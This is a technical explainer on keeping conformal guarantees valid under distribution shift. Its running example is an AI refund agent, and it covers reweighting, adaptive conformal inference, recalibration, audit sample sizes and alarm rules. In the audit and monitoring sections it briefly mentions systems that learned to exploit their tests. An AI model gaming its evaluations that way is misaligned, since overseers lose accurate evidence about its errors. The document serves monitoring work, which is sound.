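A conformal guarantee can fail completely when the data change. In August 2026, Li tested this with the security system that sorts network traffic into five categories. Li trained and calibrated six models on one collection of traffic, ran them on 2,000 items from another, and then repeated the test with the collections swapped. In all 12 combinations of model and direction, every shortlist missed the correct category. The models' top answers were right between 0.6% and 78% of the time, so the shortlists failed even when a model usually ranked the correct category first.

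The cause was the threshold, which calibration had set very high because the models were nearly certain about familiar traffic. In one case, a category needed a probability of at least 98.8% to be shortlisted, but Qwen-3 32B never gave the correct category more than 86.6% on the new traffic.

The failure was easy to detect without knowing any correct answers, because between 96% and 100% of the shortlists were empty, compared with about 4% on familiar traffic. A system that refers empty shortlists to a person would have made few errors itself, but it would have referred nearly every case. This check depends on the model becoming less confident when the data change. If the model stayed confident but wrong, the shortlists would not be empty and the check would miss the failure.

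### Reweighting old runs

If the shop knows how its mix of requests has changed, it can reweight its old runs instead of running new tests. Foreign-currency requests have doubled from 8% to 16%, so each one in the old sample now counts as 2 runs. The others have fallen from 92% to 84%, so each counts as 0.91. The 12 failures, all on foreign-currency requests, now count as 24 out of 300, which gives the new failure rate of 8%.

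The same weights tighten the rule for accepting results. With a 2% budget, conformal risk control allowed 5 accepted failures in 300 runs. Each failure now counts double, including the one the method adds for the next request. The limit therefore falls to 2, since (2 × 2 + 2)/302 is just under 2%.

According to *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), reweighting works only if the chance of each outcome, given the details of the request, is the same as before, and the ratio of new to old frequencies is known or very accurately estimated. The shop can easily count requests in each currency. But reweighting can't correct for a model update, which changes how often the agent fails on the same request, or for gift cards if the old sample contained none.

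It also can't add information. The 8% estimate relies on 24 foreign-currency requests, 12 of which failed. The exact 95% interval for their failure rate is 29% to 71%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.7% to 11.3%, even if the agent never fails on other requests.

### ToolChain-CRC when runs drift

Often nobody knows how the mix has changed. ToolChain-CRC, which calibrates a rule for accepting complete runs, then gives more weight to old runs that resemble the current ones. Opoku and Banahene measure how much evidence remains with the effective sample size,

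(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

This is 300 if 300 runs have equal weight and 10 if ten runs share all the weight equally.

Their theorem needs an assumption about how fast the failure rate can change as runs become less similar to the old ones. The guaranteed limit is then the target plus that rate of change multiplied by the distance between old and current runs. The rule must also stay below the target by

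√(ln(m/δ)/(2 × effective sample size)),

where m is the number of thresholds it considers and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails.

In its most realistic test, ToolChain-CRC met its 8% target where a fixed threshold failed, but the theorem doesn't explain this success. With an average effective sample size of about 321 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a gap of more than 8 percentage points if the rule considers more than three thresholds, and no threshold could have met that requirement.

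Opoku and Banahene also estimated the whole drift margin, which combines the required gap with the allowance for distance, on a different simulated benchmark. After the shift, the median margin was 67.5 percentage points, so the theory ruled out very little. Only 0.3% of runs were both accepted and wrong, but the system accepted just 2.3% of runs, and about one in eight of the accepted runs was wrong. They present the margin as a warning that the calibration data are losing their relevance, and when it is this large, the sensible response is to collect new data.

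### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès avoid assumptions about the shift by learning from each error. In the shop's example, a model shortlists resolutions for each request and should miss the right one at most 10% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference changes the level it aims for after every request:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the 10% target, αₜ is the level used for request t, errₜ is 1 if the shortlist missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, one miss lowers the level from 10% to 9.55%, which makes later shortlists longer. Each hit raises it by 0.05 percentage points. The level therefore stays the same on average if there is one miss for every nine hits.

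For any sequence of data whatsoever, after T requests the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

For the shop, this bound is 181/T after T requests. After 1,000 requests, the miss rate could still be 18 percentage points off target, and guaranteeing that it is within one point takes 18,100 requests. The method also requires feedback on whether each shortlist was right. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a week and learns the true outcome of only 5% of them, collecting 18,100 outcomes would take about seven years.

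This is a worst case, and a larger γ reduces the number of outcomes needed. With γ = 0.05, 1,900 are enough, but three misses in a row would push the level below zero, and the model would then shortlist every resolution.

The method can adapt well in practice. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much the prices of 12 stocks would vary, with a target of 90% coverage. They show detailed results for four of the stocks, which they picked because a fixed rule clearly failed on them. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected by chance. The fixed rule failed badly on Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

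A correct long-run error rate provides little assurance about the next customer. For example, a rule that lists all four resolutions for nine out of every ten requests and none for the tenth misses exactly 10% of the time, but it is useless because it never narrows down the options.

Later methods do more to speed up adaptation than to address this limit. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods, but these become bounds on coverage only if coverage changes smoothly with the level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reacts faster by also revising earlier calculations, but its guarantee is still a long-run average. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), steps that shrink at a suitable rate let the threshold settle when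 the data are i.i.d. Small steps, however, respond slowly to the next change.

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, tested the adaptive method on 50 agents. They forecast a score for each agent that combines benchmark results, popularity, online comments and developer activity. After a new release of the coding agent Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over 48 hours. Intervals from fixed methods kept their width and missed the actual score more often. This test was much easier than the shop's problem because new scores arrived every hour and nobody had to check whether an agent had done its work correctly.

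Without adaptation, the intervals for the 15 agents whose ratings varied most between sources contained the true score 64.6% of the time on average, against a target of 80%. Calibrating those agents separately raised this to 80.4% but made the intervals 22% wider. The paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports 80% coverage for the other 35 agents, which would make the average over all 50 about 75%, but it gives that average as 80.4%.

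### Recalibrating on recent runs

The most direct repair is to label recent runs and use them to reset the threshold. This restores the original kind of guarantee, whether average or high-confidence, for requests like those in the new sample. It works after any change, including a model update, as long as conditions then stay stable for a while.

The shop has to choose how many weeks of labeled runs to use. At 50 runs a week, it takes six weeks to collect 300. If the failure rate rose from 4% to 8% three weeks ago, the six-week sample averages 6%, and a threshold based on it would be too loose for today's requests. A three-week sample would be up to date but would contain only 150 runs.

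The labels also need the right weights. Suppose the rule accepts 1,000 refunds a week and passes 250 to a person. The shop learns the right answer for all 250, and for the 50 accepted refunds it audits. Accepted refunds make up 80% of all refunds but only 17% of the labeled ones, so each audited refund must count 20 times as much as one that went to a person.

### How long an audit takes to support a 1% claim

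Each week, a program picks 50 of the 1,000 accepted refunds at random, and a reviewer checks them without seeing their scores. At five minutes each, this takes just over four hours. The sample has to include high-scoring runs because customers who learn to satisfy the verifier get wrong refunds accepted with high scores, which an audit of only doubtful cases would miss.

To claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of accepted refunds are wrong, the shop needs 299 audits without an error, which takes six weeks. Any errors make the wait longer:

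| Errors found | Audits needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 6 |
| 1 | 473 | 10 |
| 2 | 628 | 13 |
| 3 | 773 | 16 |

Before the audit starts, the shop must decide how many weeks to run it. A confidence sequence would let the shop check the results every week and stop as soon as they are sufficient, but even the better of the two earlier betting schemes needs 367 clean audits, or eight weeks of auditing.

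A system that wrongly accepts only 0.5% of refunds may not pass the audit, because its chance of making at most three errors in 16 weeks is 43%. In the shop's original test, 3 of 240 accepted results were wrong, or 1.25%. If that is the true rate, the audit is unlikely ever to support a claim that at most 1% of accepted refunds are wrong.

The bound also applies to the six weeks as a whole, so the error rate in the latest week can be higher. If every accepted refund was right for five weeks and an update then made 3% of them wrong, the sixth week's 50 audits would still find no errors 22% of the time. In that case, the shop would correctly report an error rate below 1% for the whole period while paying 30 wrong refunds a week.

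Regular updates make the problem worse, because audits of an old version don't count toward a claim about the new one. A shop that updates its agent every four weeks collects 200 audits per version, which support a bound no tighter than 1.5% even if all are clean. To collect 300 before the next update, it would have to audit 7.5% of refunds.

### Deciding in advance when to retest

Audits can also serve as an alarm. The shop might accept an error rate of 1% and stop to investigate if a week's 50 audits find four or more errors. At a true rate of 1%, this rule has about an 8% chance of a false alarm over a year. Lowering the limit to three errors would raise the chance to 51%. The table shows how quickly the four-error rule detects a rise in the true rate.

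| New error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait | Wrong refunds paid by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 56 weeks | About 1,100 |
| 4% | 14% | 7 weeks | About 290 |
| 8% | 57% | 1.7 weeks | About 140 |

Small increases in the error rate do the most damage because they take a long time to notice. Adding up evidence from week to week works better than judging each week alone. If the shop bets $1 against a 1% error rate, doubling its stake after each error and reducing it by about 1% after each correct refund, the stake would reach $12.50 roughly 15 weeks after the rate rises to 2%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that the stake ever reaches $12.50 is at most 8%. The 15-week figure assumes that the bet starts when the error rate rises. A bet that had already run for months at a low error rate would have lost most of its stake, so practical change detectors keep starting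 new bets and allow for the extra false alarms.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers teams that release changes based on test scores and audit a random share of the releases against real outcomes. Its checks are valid at any audit rate above zero, and a higher rate mainly gives results sooner. In simulations where systems had learned to exploit the test, the method detected the problem in 96% of trials with 40% of releases audited.

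Grades from a model can also help with monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference for this purpose. When a question-answering model received prompts it could not answer, the method raised the alarm significantly sooner, and its false alarm rate stayed below the target throughout. More accurate labeling models gave tighter bounds.

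Some events should trigger a retest without waiting for an audit. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases with known answers and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or settings change. If the results get clearly worse, the team pauses or returns to the old version. The shop could keep 300 old requests for this. Rerunning them would reveal a change in the agent but not in the customers, so the shop also needs a limit on the share of foreign-currency requests. If half of these requests fail, the shop's 6.5% claim no longer holds once they exceed 13% of the total. A limit of 10% would give the shop time to react.

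*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) advises teams to write down the thresholds and how they will respond when one is crossed, such as by stopping automatic decisions, collecting a new audit sample or adding human review. It also warns that a shift detector can miss subtle changes, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that the old guarantee still holds.

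Each retest is another chance to certify a bad version. If the shop certifies a new version every month at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 certificates is wrong could be as high as 46%. To keep that chance at 5%, the shop could allow each certificate a twelfth of the 5%, which raises the number of failure-free runs needed to claim a failure rate below 1% from 299 to 546. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) also divides up a total error allowance, which keeps one limit on false alarms across any number of changes to the model, the documents it searches and the threshold. Such a limit holds only if the team counts every attempt at certification, including the failed ones.

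### Late and missing outcomes

A reviewer can check a refund's amount the same day. Other errors take weeks to appear, as when a returned parcel turns out to be empty or a bank reverses a payment. Counting cases as correct before their outcomes are known makes recent weeks look better than they are, and the bias is worst just after something breaks.

The shop can set a fixed waiting period, such as four weeks, and calculate its bound only from refunds at least that old. The first 1% claim would then come after ten weeks instead of six and would apply to refunds one to two months old. Faster checks, such as comparing account balances, can give early warning in the meantime.

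Some audits cannot determine whether the agent acted correctly. Suppose the shop audits 300 refunds, finds that 294 were right, and cannot settle the other six because the customers did not reply. If it counts the six as correct, the upper bound on the rate of wrong refunds is 1.0%. If it counts them as wrong, the bound is 3.9%. Leaving them out gives almost the same bound as counting them as correct, but is justified only if wrong refunds are no more likely to go unanswered than right ones. That assumption may not hold, because a customer who received $400 instead of $40 has a good reason not to reply.
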